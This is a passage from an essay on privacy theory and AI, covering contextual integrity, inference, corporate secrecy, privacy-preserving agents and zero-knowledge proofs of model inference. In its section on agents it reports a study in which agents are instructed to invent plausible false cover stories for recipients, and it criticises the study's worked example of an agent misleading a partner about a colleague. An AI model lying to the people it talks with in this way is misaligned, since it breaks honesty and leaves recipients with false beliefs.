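On either view, the person who gave her age to one clinic and her postcode to another loses privacy if the clinics share records. She carefully used the power that Hughes described when she chose what to reveal to each clinic, but she is not the right kind of source of what the clinics then tell each other.

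The two views also differ when someone reveals a fact under pressure. A job applicant may prove that she has no criminal record only because the employer would otherwise reject her. On the access view, she loses the same amount of privacy as if she had volunteered the proof. A defender of source control can say that she loses more, because coercion can stop a person from being the right kind of source of what others learn.

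## Privacy as appropriate flow, and the problem of inference

In the job applicant's case, a theorist of contextual integrity would first ask whether criminal records should pass from applicants to employers for this kind of job, and on what terms. The theorist would care less about how freely the applicant chose or how much the employer learned. A school hiring a teacher has a good reason to ask about criminal records, but a restaurant hiring a dishwasher probably doesn't.

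Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of society have different principles of justice. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argued that people mostly want information about them to flow appropriately, and that the right to privacy is not a right to control personal information or to have access to it restricted.

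### Five parameters

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains that a flow of information is appropriate, and so preserves privacy, when it fits the legitimate norms of its social context. A flow that breaches those norms violates privacy. Contexts include healthcare, education and friendship, and each has its own roles, activities, purposes and norms about information. Many of these norms are unwritten. For example, friends don't repeat what they hear about each other's marriages, and coworkers don't ask about salaries.

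Stating such a norm fully requires specifying five things. The table compares two flows of the fact that a woman has epilepsy.

| Parameter | Flow to the doctor | Flow to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The doctor's clinic |
| Recipient | Her doctor | A company where she has applied for a job |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
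| Transmission principle (the terms of the flow) | In confidence, for her treatment | For money, without her knowledge |

The first flow follows the norms of healthcare. The second breaches them, which creates a presumption against it but doesn't settle the matter, because some new flows are improvements. Nissenbaum tests a disputed flow in three ways. She first asks whose interests it serves. Here the company wants healthy staff and the patient wants the job, and many privacy debates only weigh such interests against each other. She then considers general values such as fairness and autonomy. Finally, she asks whether the flow serves the purposes of its context, a test particular to her theory. If patients fear that employers will see their records, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. The sale therefore works against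 the purpose of healthcare.

The third test doesn't always favour the patient. If she had a dangerous infection, her doctor might properly report it to public health officials against her wishes. The employer can also be an appropriate recipient. If the company hires her, she might tell her manager about the epilepsy so that colleagues know what to do during a seizure, and that disclosure would be appropriate.

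Nissenbaum rejects defining privacy as secrecy because almost every useful exchange would then involve a loss of privacy. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a taxpayer who reports her income to the tax office gives up some secrecy but no privacy. An access theorist could reply that the taxpayer has lost a little privacy but that nobody has wronged her. The two theorists would then agree about what the tax office may do and disagree mainly about what "privacy" means.

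The objection to defining privacy as control is that the subject's consent is only one transmission principle among many. A police search may require a judge's warrant, which doesn't depend on the suspect's agreement. Consent can also mean little even when people give it. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argues that clearer privacy policies can't fix a model that expects people to understand every relevant fact when they agree. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, people were angry about who received it as well as about the missing consent.

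### When others deduce what a person withholds

Ruth Gavison told a story about a priest who mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Later, a guest tells the others that he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that the guest is a murderer, though nobody said so.

Companies do the same thing with far more data. The American retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. A customer who bought vitamins and toiletries had let Target know about those purchases, but had perhaps told nobody about the pregnancy. Privacy scholars call this the problem of inference, where "inference" means drawing conclusions rather than running a model.

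This is a problem for the view that privacy is control, because the power to withhold a fact is of little use if others can deduce it from facts already disclosed. To keep that power, the customer would have to know what each purchase implies in combination with everything else the shop knows. Even that might not be enough, since analysts can find a pattern in other people's disclosures and use it to infer facts about her. The repaired version of source control, which counted Annabel's unwanted genetic diagnosis as a loss of privacy, sensibly counts this as a loss too, but it doesn't give the customer any way to prevent it.

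The credentials described earlier don't help with this problem either, because salts can't stop a verifier from inferring withheld facts from disclosed ones. If someone reveals a prescription for insulin but withholds the diagnosis, the verifier can still infer that they probably have diabetes.

On the access view, a woman loses privacy when Target infers from her purchases that she is pregnant, because Target now knows. But a midwife who infers it from her symptoms also knows, and contextual integrity better explains why only Target has done something wrong. Nissenbaum describes data as a food chain, in which facts such as a pregnancy are inferred from more basic facts such as purchases. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the basic facts, they may also hold anything they infer from them. Nissenbaum argues that the norms about pregnancy apply however someone learned of it, and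 that they may even justify stricter rules about data on vitamin purchases.

Calling this a breach of a norm about flows is slightly awkward, because Target drew the conclusion from its own records rather than receiving it from anyone. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information, and Nissenbaum is increasingly inclined to agree. A harder problem is that norms apply to kinds of information that mean something to people. Mouse clicks and raw signals from motion sensors don't, so no norm covers them until someone has turned them into a fact about a person. A model can also sort people by how they respond to an offer without forming a category anyone could name. Nissenbaum presents this as a challenge to contextual integrity itself and doesn't claim to have solved it.

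### Everything from everything

Privacy laws in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere give special protection to certain categories of data, such as health or religion. Some scholars conclude that if AI can infer those facts from shopping, photographs or electricity use, then no data is harmless, and a law that depends on separating sensitive from ordinary data protects nothing. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call the premise that AI can make such inferences "everything from everything", and they call abandoning categories because of it "privacy nihilism".

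They reply that the premise is false, and that many famous demonstrations show less than they seem to. They call this fault conceptual overfitting, which means forcing a complicated concept to fit whatever data is available. In one well-known study, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, used the answers to label each worker depressed or healthy, and trained a model to predict the label from the colours in the worker's social media photographs. The model learned to predict a questionnaire result rather than a diagnosis, since a clinician would treat the questionnaire as one piece of evidence alongside interviews and medical history.

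Other projects base one inference on another. One used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then inferred an emotion from the movement, so errors in the first step carried over into the second. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also ask what 72% accuracy means for a model that tells Democrats from Republicans by their faces, when nobody can say what accuracy would be high enough or why faces should reveal politics. They contrast these projects with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It learned from measurements that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed over decades, and a mature theory explained why the data was relevant.

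The reply works against the claim that "everything" can be inferred, but the case against categories requires only that many sensitive facts can be inferred from ordinary data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI's power to draw inferences is an unprecedented challenge for regulation. Two of the studies they criticise most closely date from 2016 and 2017, and language models can now infer a person's location or income from text that looks innocuous. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to predict what the recipient of a message will infer. Wrong inferences can also do harm. If an insurer wrongly concludes that someone is depressed, it has learned no fact about her, so on the access view she may have lost no privacy, but she still pays a higher premium.

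Engelmann and Nissenbaum's positive proposal is more persuasive. They would keep categories of data but not rely on them alone. American health privacy rules already specify who may receive which information, in what role, and what they may do with it. Similar rules could bind a retailer even when it has inferred the information itself.

### Can a normal practice be wrong?

Contextual integrity judges new practices by existing norms, so it may seem to leave no ground for complaint once people are used to a practice. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Mihailis Diamantis imagines what would happen if courts adopted the theory. A company could extend its data collection in small steps, none surprising enough to provoke a lawsuit, and each step would become the baseline for the next. Judges' mistakes would also add up toward more collection, because a company can slightly alter a wrongly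 forbidden practice and try again, while people adapt to a wrongly permitted one and their new expectations become the norm. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's own admission that the framework "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) argue that contextual integrity can't now find fault with posting photographs online, because the practice became normal before anyone could use the pictures to generate fake pornography. They also say that the theory leaves out deduced information. This is true of raw signals but not of facts like a pregnancy.

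Nissenbaum answers that established norms have only a presumption in their favour. They must pass the same three tests as anything new, and an evaluator can apply those tests without an older practice to compare against. A university that has always posted exam marks on a public noticeboard could therefore be violating its students' privacy if the display humiliates weaker students and does nothing for their learning.

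This shows that a practice can be normal and still wrong under the theory. But the verdict then rests mostly on values rather than norms, and Diamantis complains that the theory doesn't rank values such as freedom, efficiency and security. Companies that can afford expensive lawyers would presumably benefit from that vagueness. Consent is a firmer standard in principle, but it works badly in practice, and Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory would protect privacy better.

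Gajavalli and colleagues would judge practices by the harm they do. They asked 400 students about AI that infers personal traits to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose whom to hire. The students expected harms such as stereotyping and discrimination even from data they didn't consider especially private. A test based on harm has the advantage of not depending on what is normal, but it struggles to explain why it is wrong for a stranger to read someone's diary if the stranger tells nobody and does nothing about it.

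### Agents that disclose on a person's behalf

People increasingly leave these judgements to AI agents, language models that can read someone's email and calendar, send messages and use other services. An agent has to decide many times a day what to tell whom. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, who concluded that consent given once, in advance, suits agents badly. An agent told to book a table may give its user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a booking and try another, while the first restaurant still has the address. The experts disagreed about whether to revise contextual integrity for agents, supplement it or discard it.

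Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, tested how an agent should answer when someone asks for more than its user wants to reveal. In a typical case, an employee needs time off for a job interview and doesn't want the manager to know why. Seven models wrote replies for 792 such scenarios under four instructions: protect nothing, omit the private fact, describe it truthfully but vaguely, or replace it with a plausible falsehood. Another model played the recipient and asked two rounds of natural follow-up questions. A separate model then read the conversation and tried to guess the private facts, scoring 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for the right category. The combined score multiplies the share of information protected by the usefulness of the conversation. The first two columns below are averages over the seven models.

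| Instruction | Information leaked (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect nothing | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Omit | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Be vague | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Invent a cover story | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that cover stories offer the best balance between privacy and usefulness. Omission leaked the least in all seven models, so the advantage of cover stories comes from their usefulness. Vague truths came last, apparently because they sound evasive and invite further questions.

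A cover story is also a lie, so it isn't selective disclosure. Xiao and colleagues call it "disclosure management" and argue that a manager needs to plan for an absence, not to know the reason for it. They compare it to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session, but that phrase is vague and true, and vague truths did worst of the strategies in their experiment. They also restrict cover stories to facts about the user. Yet in their worked example, a woman asks her partner about a colleague's disciplinary case, and the agent tells her that she has mixed up the names and blames an invented man for a milder offence. She comes away with false beliefs about other people and about her own memory. An agent presenting a signed credential couldn't do this, because it can withhold the credential's statements but can't change them.

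Staab and colleagues studied longer assignments. They built 986 sequences of office and household tasks, 5,873 tasks in all, in which an agent works through a person's mail, calendar and notes. In one sequence, the agent has to send a plant sitter the door code and care instructions without mentioning unrelated private matters. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. This simplifies contextual integrity, because the list specifies who may receive a fact but not on what terms.

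Ordinary agents did the tasks well, but depending on the model, they completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of the sequences without a detected leak. When Staab and colleagues also told three of the models to protect privacy, the share of leak-free tasks changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell in two of them.

PrivacyFlow, the proposed remedy, makes the agent plan before it acts. The agent notes where each piece of information came from and why, lists what each recipient already knows, and works out what the recipient could deduce by combining that with the new information. It then sends a trimmed version, refuses, or asks the user. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a detected leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. Usefulness fell in all six models, slightly in Gemini 3.8 Flash (from 0.970 to 0.942) and much more in DeepSeek V3.2 (from 0.902 to 0.716). GPT-5.4 consulted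 the user in 89.4% of its tasks, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. The user was another model, which approved nearly everything.

These results suggest that a useful disclosure can often be much smaller than the one an agent makes unprompted. Between 86% and 92% of the ordinary agents' leaks happened on tasks they completed successfully, and the most common cause was sharing too much. But Staab and colleagues designed every task to be possible without a leak, so the experiment can't show how often a minimal disclosure exists in real life. Even so, PrivacyFlow often failed to find the minimum. In half of the 200 failures they examined, the agent had chosen more revealing content than the task required, such as a full street address for someone who only needed to confirm a postcode.

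Sometimes a message can't be useful without revealing the secret. An employee who asks for flexible hours around chemotherapy reveals the illness however the agent words the request. Xiao and colleagues found that agents protected people least well in cases like this, where the recipient had institutional power and the fact could lead to discrimination. How much a message reveals also depends on who reads it. In one of its failures, PrivacyFlow wrote "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money. Most readers would learn little from the phrase, but the hospital could look up the patient's records.

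### Protected data and unwanted flows

Even a disclosure that reveals as little as possible can be wrong to make. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, argue that privacy-preserving techniques can legitimize surveillance by addressing a narrower problem than the one that matters. Many privacy laws apply only to data that identifies people, so a company that never holds such data in readable form may escape them.

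One of their examples is an arrangement between Google and Mastercard. Private set intersection lets two companies match their records about the same people without showing each other their lists. If one company knows who saw an advertisement and the other knows who bought the product, they can learn together whether the advertisement worked. Yew and colleagues assume that the cryptography works as claimed. They object that the technique joins records people created in separate parts of their lives, and that the companies can present the absence of a leak as if it settled whether they should have joined the records.

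The same family of techniques has uses that are much easier to defend. In Boston, institutions pooled encrypted wage data to measure pay gaps by race and gender. Each contributor knew beforehand which data the study would use and exactly what it would calculate, and chose to take part for that purpose. The two cases are mathematically similar, but they differ in who agreed to the calculation and what it was for. A proof that nobody saw the underlying records doesn't establish either. An enclave would protect the hospital patients' notes equally well whether a model was summarising them for a doctor or ranking the patients by expected cost for an insurer.

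## Can a company's secrets count as privacy?

Like the patients in the hospital example, the developer withholds information, namely its weights, its data sources and perhaps some of its test results. Westin's definition of privacy covers this, because it applies to "groups, or institutions" as well as individuals. Descheemaeker (2024) notes in *Legal Persons and the Right to Privacy* that Westin's account of organisational privacy included trade secrets, membership and internal disputes. Most later theorists wrote about individuals, and their examples of diaries and webcams don't transfer easily to companies.

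The definitions of privacy apply quite well to companies. Some facts are about a company rather than about anyone who works there, such as the price it would accept in a merger. On the access view, a developer has privacy about its weights if no outsider has seen them, and on the control view it has privacy if it decides who sees them. But this doesn't show that a company's secrets deserve the same protection as a patient's medical records.

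### The case for organisational privacy

Descheemaeker argues that a company can have informational privacy, though not privacy of the body or home, because it has no body and doesn't live anywhere. For example, it can reasonably expect outsiders to stay out of its board meetings. It can't feel distress when someone publishes its secrets, but a court could still forbid the publication or order compensation for the money it lost.

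Organisations also need to deliberate in confidence. Posner points out in *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978) that people choose their words carefully when they know the person they are discussing can hear them, so that person learns little. American students have a legal right to see their letters of recommendation, but most waive it because recipients learn nothing useful from a letter the student can read. An AI developer's engineers might similarly stop writing down their doubts about a model if they expected every message to become public. This is a better argument for keeping conversations private than for keeping facts private, so a developer could use it to withhold its staff's debate about a safety test but not the test score.

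A third argument is that an organisation's secrecy can protect its members. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could withhold the list, because disclosure would have restrained the members' freedom to associate. Members who sued individually would have had to reveal themselves, so the organisation was the natural party to defend them.

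Pollman (2014), in *A Corporate Right to Privacy*, treats cases like this as the model. In Pollman's view, constitutional rights exist to protect people, and a corporation should have a right only when the people behind it need the corporation to have it. Some political or religious nonprofits would qualify, but "most corporations in most circumstances" would not. An AI developer's employees have an interest in keeping their personnel files private, but telling an outsider how many chips trained a model exposes nobody's private life.

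Orts and Sepinwall, in *Privacy and Organizational Persons*, reply that some rights are "primary", belonging to the organisation itself, while others are "secondary", asserted on behalf of its members. They also distinguish between privacy in decisions, in information and in places. Because organisations and privacy both take so many forms, they think courts should decide case by case, with no presumption against organisations. They have a point about the word "most", since nobody has surveyed the circumstances in which corporations might claim privacy. But a primary right must still protect some interest, and an AI developer's most obvious interest is commercial, which trade secret law already covers.

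### The case against, and what courts have decided

American courts have usually denied companies the right to sue for invasion of privacy. In *Rethinking the Rule against Corporate Privacy Rights*, Allen (1987) finds three reasons in their decisions: companies are artificial and have no feelings, privacy law exists to compensate people for hurt feelings, and other laws already protect companies. Allen thinks the courts relied too mechanically on the first two, since judges can extend an old right to new purposes.

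The third reason isn't always true either. In one New Jersey case, a woman suspected an oil storage company next door of breaking regulations. She watched its staff from a tree house with binoculars, a telescope and a camera. The company couldn't sue for trespass because she never entered its land, and the court rejected its privacy claim, so it had no remedy. This seems a good result if she was right about the violations. The employees she watched might have had a better complaint than the company.

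Companies also have more power than most individuals, and they owe duties to the public. In a 1950 case about the Morton Salt company, the US Supreme Court reasoned that corporations affect society collectively and exist by legal privilege, so the government may check that they obey the law. *Privacy and Organizational Persons* adds that large companies also threaten privacy, because they can search the digital records of many people's lives. *The Missing Regulatory State* (Van Loo, 2019) distinguishes regulators' monitoring of businesses from surveillance of people, and calls the tension between regulation and privacy "largely illusory".

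The table lists the main cases that Pollman and Descheemaeker discuss.

| Case | What the organisation wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Salt (US, 1950) | To avoid filing reports on its trade practices | Lost; corporations have "no equality with individuals" in privacy |
| NAACP (US, 1958) | To keep its membership list from the state | Won, to protect its members |
| Hubbard (US, 1980) | The Church of Scientology wanted to keep seized documents from the public | The court recognised a privacy interest and stressed that this corporation was a church |
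| Broadcasting Standards Commission (England, 2000) | Dixons, an electronics retailer, wanted to complain that the BBC had secretly filmed in its shops | Allowed to complain under a broadcasting statute |
| Lenah Game Meats (Australia, 2001) | To stop a broadcast of secret film from its possum meat factory | Lost; one judge of six was open to corporate privacy |
| Fleck (US, 2006) | A social club for gay men challenged a ban on live sex act businesses | Lost; the court said corporations have no private lives |
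| AT&T (US, 2011) | To block the release of government-held documents about it, under an exemption for "personal privacy" | Lost; the exemption doesn't cover corporations |

Organisations did best when the court saw people with shared beliefs behind them. Having "members" didn't help Fleck, because the court regarded them as customers. Dixons is an exception, but the judges were interpreting a statute about broadcasting standards. One of them, Lord Mustill, added that a company has "no sensitivities to wound, and no selfhood to protect". The US Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether corporations have a constitutional right to privacy.

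Descheemaeker considers the law muddled, and argues that it should either give companies the personal rights they are capable of having or stop calling them persons. Pollman's approach avoids this choice by considering what a particular right is for and whom it would protect. A company can then own property and sign contracts without automatically having every right of a human being.

### Trade secrets

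Trade secret law protects companies more reliably. Under the main American federal statute, information qualifies if it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights that anyone can download don't qualify, but the weights of a closed model should qualify easily, since they cost a great deal to produce, a rival could use a copy at once, and developers guard them closely.

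The first condition reflects the purpose of the law. Posner argues that companies would invest less in producing useful information if competitors could take it. He would therefore protect business secrets more strongly than most personal facts, which he thinks people often conceal to "manipulate the world around them by selective disclosure". His view of personal facts is harsh on a patient who hides a diagnosis from her employer, but his argument about investment is a good reason to protect a costly training method.

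Posner's argument also supports limits on what companies may hide. He suggests that the law can make a homeowner tell a buyer about hidden defects, because the owner learned of them at almost no cost, and having to disclose them won't discourage owners from learning about their houses. A developer that knows its model gives dangerous medical advice is in a similar position, except that testing a model costs money. If developers had to publish every bad result, some might test less. But a law could prevent this by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure.

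The second condition makes trade secrecy quite different from privacy. A person who carelessly leaves a diary in a café still has a claim that strangers shouldn't read it, but a company that routinely left its formulas in public would probably lose its legal protection. A company can also sell a trade secret, but a person can't sell her right to privacy. And trade secret law forbids improper methods of discovering a secret, but it generally allows rivals to discover it independently or by studying a product they bought. In 1970, an American court ruled against photographers who had taken aerial pictures of a chemical plant under construction. The court called the interest at stake "commercial privacy", though Pollman cites a suggestion that "unfair competition" would have been a better name.

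A company can disclose a trade secret without losing its legal protection. If an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement before examining a model's weights, competitors still don't know them, and the agreement counts as one of the developer's reasonable measures to keep them secret. The developer can lose the protection if it shows the weights to someone who has no duty to keep them confidential. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to insist on confidentiality terms, but usually not to refuse an audit altogether.

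A secret can leak despite an agreement, and suing afterwards can be difficult. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the AI developer xAI failed even to plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

Public disclosure creates a sharper conflict. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI has sued, and LawAI reports its argument that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets and so take its property unconstitutionally. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, the judge criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But the judge also found "a distinct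 possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and it had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries, which suggests a developer can comply without giving away its most valuable secrets. It may also mean the summaries reveal little, since the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works.

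### Four reasons for withholding information

AI developers often defend secrecy by appealing to several interests at once. These interests belong to different people and justify different limits on disclosure.

| Interest | Whose it is | What it can justify withholding | What it doesn't justify withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | People who send prompts | Their prompts and the model's answers | Results on an auditor's own test questions |
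| Privacy of people in the training data | People whose information the developer collected | Records about them, and weights from which someone could extract those records | The fact that the data includes personal information |
| Commercial advantage | The developer | Valuable methods and data sources, from competitors | The same information, from an auditor who must keep it confidential |
| Security | The developer and anyone a misused model could harm | Weights and working methods of attack, from people who might steal or misuse them | The existence of a weakness, from customers whom it endangers |

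A developer can't waive its users' privacy for them, and users can assert it against the developer. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports on one such case, a proposed class action by a user of xAI's chatbot. Companies also invoke their users' privacy for their own benefit. *Privacy Pretexts* describes financial institutions that withheld files from a regulator investigating them, saying they had to protect customers' data. Such claims usually contain "an element of truth", according to the article. A regulator can test them by asking for totals or for records without personal details. If nobody could identify a customer from that information and the company still refuses, it probably has another motive.

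People whose information is in the training data may never have dealt with the developer, and their privacy can require disclosure as well as secrecy. A woman can't object to a developer's use of her medical records if she doesn't know about it. Her interest in knowing can conflict with the developer's commercial interest in hiding its sources. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose in a summary whether the data contains personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) explains.

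Commercial advantage is the only one of the four interests whose loss money can fully compensate, and it disappears once competitors work out the secret for themselves. It also shouldn't justify hiding everything that would cost a developer sales. If customers would leave after learning that a model fails a safety test, the developer's advantage comes from their ignorance, and Posner's argument about investment gives no reason to protect that. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, look for legal limits on secrecy claims where the public interest is pressing.

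Security can justify stricter limits on disclosure than commercial advantage can. A confidentiality agreement may preserve a trade secret, but it won't stop a thief, so it is safer to let an auditor test the weights where they are than to send the auditor a copy. A developer that no longer cares about profit still can't waive the security interest, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model could harm other people. But some security secrets are temporary, because a method of attack becomes less dangerous once the developer has fixed the weakness.

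Suppose the auditor's credential for the hospital lists two weaknesses. The model sometimes gives adult doses for children, and a certain prompt makes it repeat patient records from its training data. Security and those patients' privacy are good reasons to withhold the wording of the prompt until the developer fixes the problem. The developer might also have a commercial reason to keep its planned fix from competitors. But none of the four interests justifies hiding the dosing errors from the hospital.

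## Proving facts about a deployed model with cryptography

A developer that owes the hospital the truth about dosing errors may still lie, and a law or contract can punish the lie only after somebody discovers it. Many cryptographers would rather make it impossible for the developer to get a false claim accepted. They think a developer should attach a mathematical proof to each claim about its model, so that the hospital can check the proof instead of having to trust the developer. A signature isn't enough, because a provider's signed receipt is only "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect" (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

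Until recently the main problem was cost. An early system called ZKML took about an hour, on 128 virtual processor cores, to prove one run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters (another word for weights). In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a model almost 5,000 times as large and proves about 110 tokens a second on one chip. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

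### From a prompt to a proof

To give the hospital the proof it wanted earlier, the developer must show that it knows weights *W* that match a published commitment, and that applying *W* to the hospital's prompt gives this answer.

The developer starts by committing to the weights. The simple commitment described earlier can only be opened all at once, which would reveal the whole model, so proof systems use commitments that the developer can open at chosen points. In one common design, called a Merkle tree, the developer cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. That final hash is the commitment. To show that a piece belongs to the data, the developer reveals the piece and the few other hashes needed to recompute the final hash from it.

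Next the model answers the prompt, and the developer turns the whole computation into equations over a finite field. The usual finite field is the set of whole numbers below some prime, with arithmetic that wraps around. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. This arithmetic is exact, whereas AI chips use decimals and round them at every step, so the developer converts the weights to whole numbers. For example, 0.37 might become 37, with a note to divide by 100 later.

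The developer then has to show that it knows values for all the intermediate steps that satisfy every equation. It can't share the values with the hospital, because they would reveal the weights. Instead, it answers random challenges that it could almost never answer correctly if any equation were false. The hospital checks the answers, which takes far less work than running the model.

Exchanging messages with every customer would be impractical, so the developer computes the challenges itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't choose convenient challenges, because changing anything in the proof changes the hash. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later. The result is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no interaction.

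### Sumcheck with four numbers

A language model's computation is mostly multiplying weights by incoming values and adding up the results. The sumcheck protocol can prove that such sums are correct. Suppose the developer claims that four terms add up to 27.

| Position (*x*, *y*) | Weight | Incoming value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
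| 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

There is a simple formula for each column that gives the right number at all four positions:

- weights: *w*(*x*, *y*) = 2 − *x* + *y* + 2*xy*
- incoming values: *a*(*x*, *y*) = 5 − 3*x* − 4*y* + 5*xy*

These formulas also give values at positions that aren't in the table, such as (3, 2), and the protocol depends on this.

In the first round, the developer adds up the products over *y* only and leaves *x* as an unknown. The developer sends the hospital the result, *g*(*x*) = 13 − 4*x* + 5*x*². The hospital checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 13 + 14 = 27. It then picks a random number, say 3, and calculates *g*(3) = 46. The developer now has to show that the products add up to 46 when *x* is 3.

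In the second round it sends *h*(*y*) = 4 − 39*y* + 77*y*². The hospital checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 4 + 42 = 46, picks another random number, say 2, and calculates *h*(2) = 234. In the final check, the two formulas give *w*(3, 2) = 13 and *a*(3, 2) = 18. Their product is 234, which matches *h*(2), so the hospital accepts.

If the developer claims a total of 30, the true *g* won't work, because *g*(0) + *g*(1) is 27. The developer has to send something else, such as 13 − *x* + 5*x*², which passes the first check. But at *x* = 3 it gives 55 instead of 46, so the developer has to defend another false number in the next round. At the end, the hospital compares the result with the true product. The developer gets away with the false total only if a random challenge lands where the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so if the field has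 about 2⁶⁴ numbers, the chance of such a match in any one round is at most about one in nine quintillion.

Four terms took two rounds, and a billion terms would take only thirty. (I used ordinary arithmetic here, but a real proof does the same thing modulo a prime.)

The hospital can't calculate the 13 itself because it doesn't know the weights, so the developer opens its commitment to the weights at that point. The 18 depends on values from the model's previous layer, so it becomes a new claim for another sumcheck to prove. This repeats layer by layer back to the prompt, which the hospital knows. The numbers in this example would leak something about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version hides them with random masks chosen so that the checks still work.

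### Why non-linear steps cost more

Sumcheck suits matrix multiplication because the operation involves only multiplying and adding. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications. But Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the prover's work grows only with the size of the matrices, which here is a few million entries.

Other steps in a language model are hard to express this way. Turning scores into probabilities requires exponentials, and keeping values in a manageable range requires square roots. Even checking whether a number is negative is awkward in a finite field, because −1 and 6 are the same number modulo 7. Provers usually handle these steps with a table that lists every permitted input and its correct output. The developer commits to the table and proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table. A table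 for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, and each value that passes through the step needs its own lookup. Rounding a product back to fewer digits requires similar checks.

An ordinary chip spends little time on these operations. They take a larger share of a prover's time, but not always most of it. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the most time-consuming part depended on the proof system and the length of the input. For one kind of training step, opening the commitments to the weights took nearly the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the time spent on intermediate values grew.

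Proving is slow for more general reasons too. AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but proof systems do arithmetic in finite fields whose elements are 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, while an ordinary run of the model can discard most of them as it goes.

### From single answers to a test score

A hospital cares less about one answer than about how often a model's answers are right. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to use proofs of individual outputs to prove a model's accuracy on a test set. The developer commits to the model's weights, runs it on every test item, proves that the model produced each output, and packages the proofs so that anyone can confirm the score without repeating the test.

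Suppose the model's 84.1% score came from 841 correct answers to 1,000 questions. The hospital has to check that all 1,000 proofs refer to the same commitment, since otherwise the developer could have used a specialist model for the hardest questions. It also has to check that the list of questions was fixed beforehand, or the developer could have run 1,200 and dropped the 200 with the worst results. It can then confirm the score by counting the correct answers. When the model later answers a question about a patient, the proof for that answer refers to the same commitment, so the hospital knows the answer came from the model that was tested.

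When South and colleagues proposed this method, provers could handle only much smaller models than the ones hospitals would now want to use. The method has needed little change since then, and faster provers have made it more practical.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Anyone can download the model's weights, but the team treated them as if they were secret.

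Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the main measurements:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip |
| Size of the proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
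| Overhead compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times the GPU time, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

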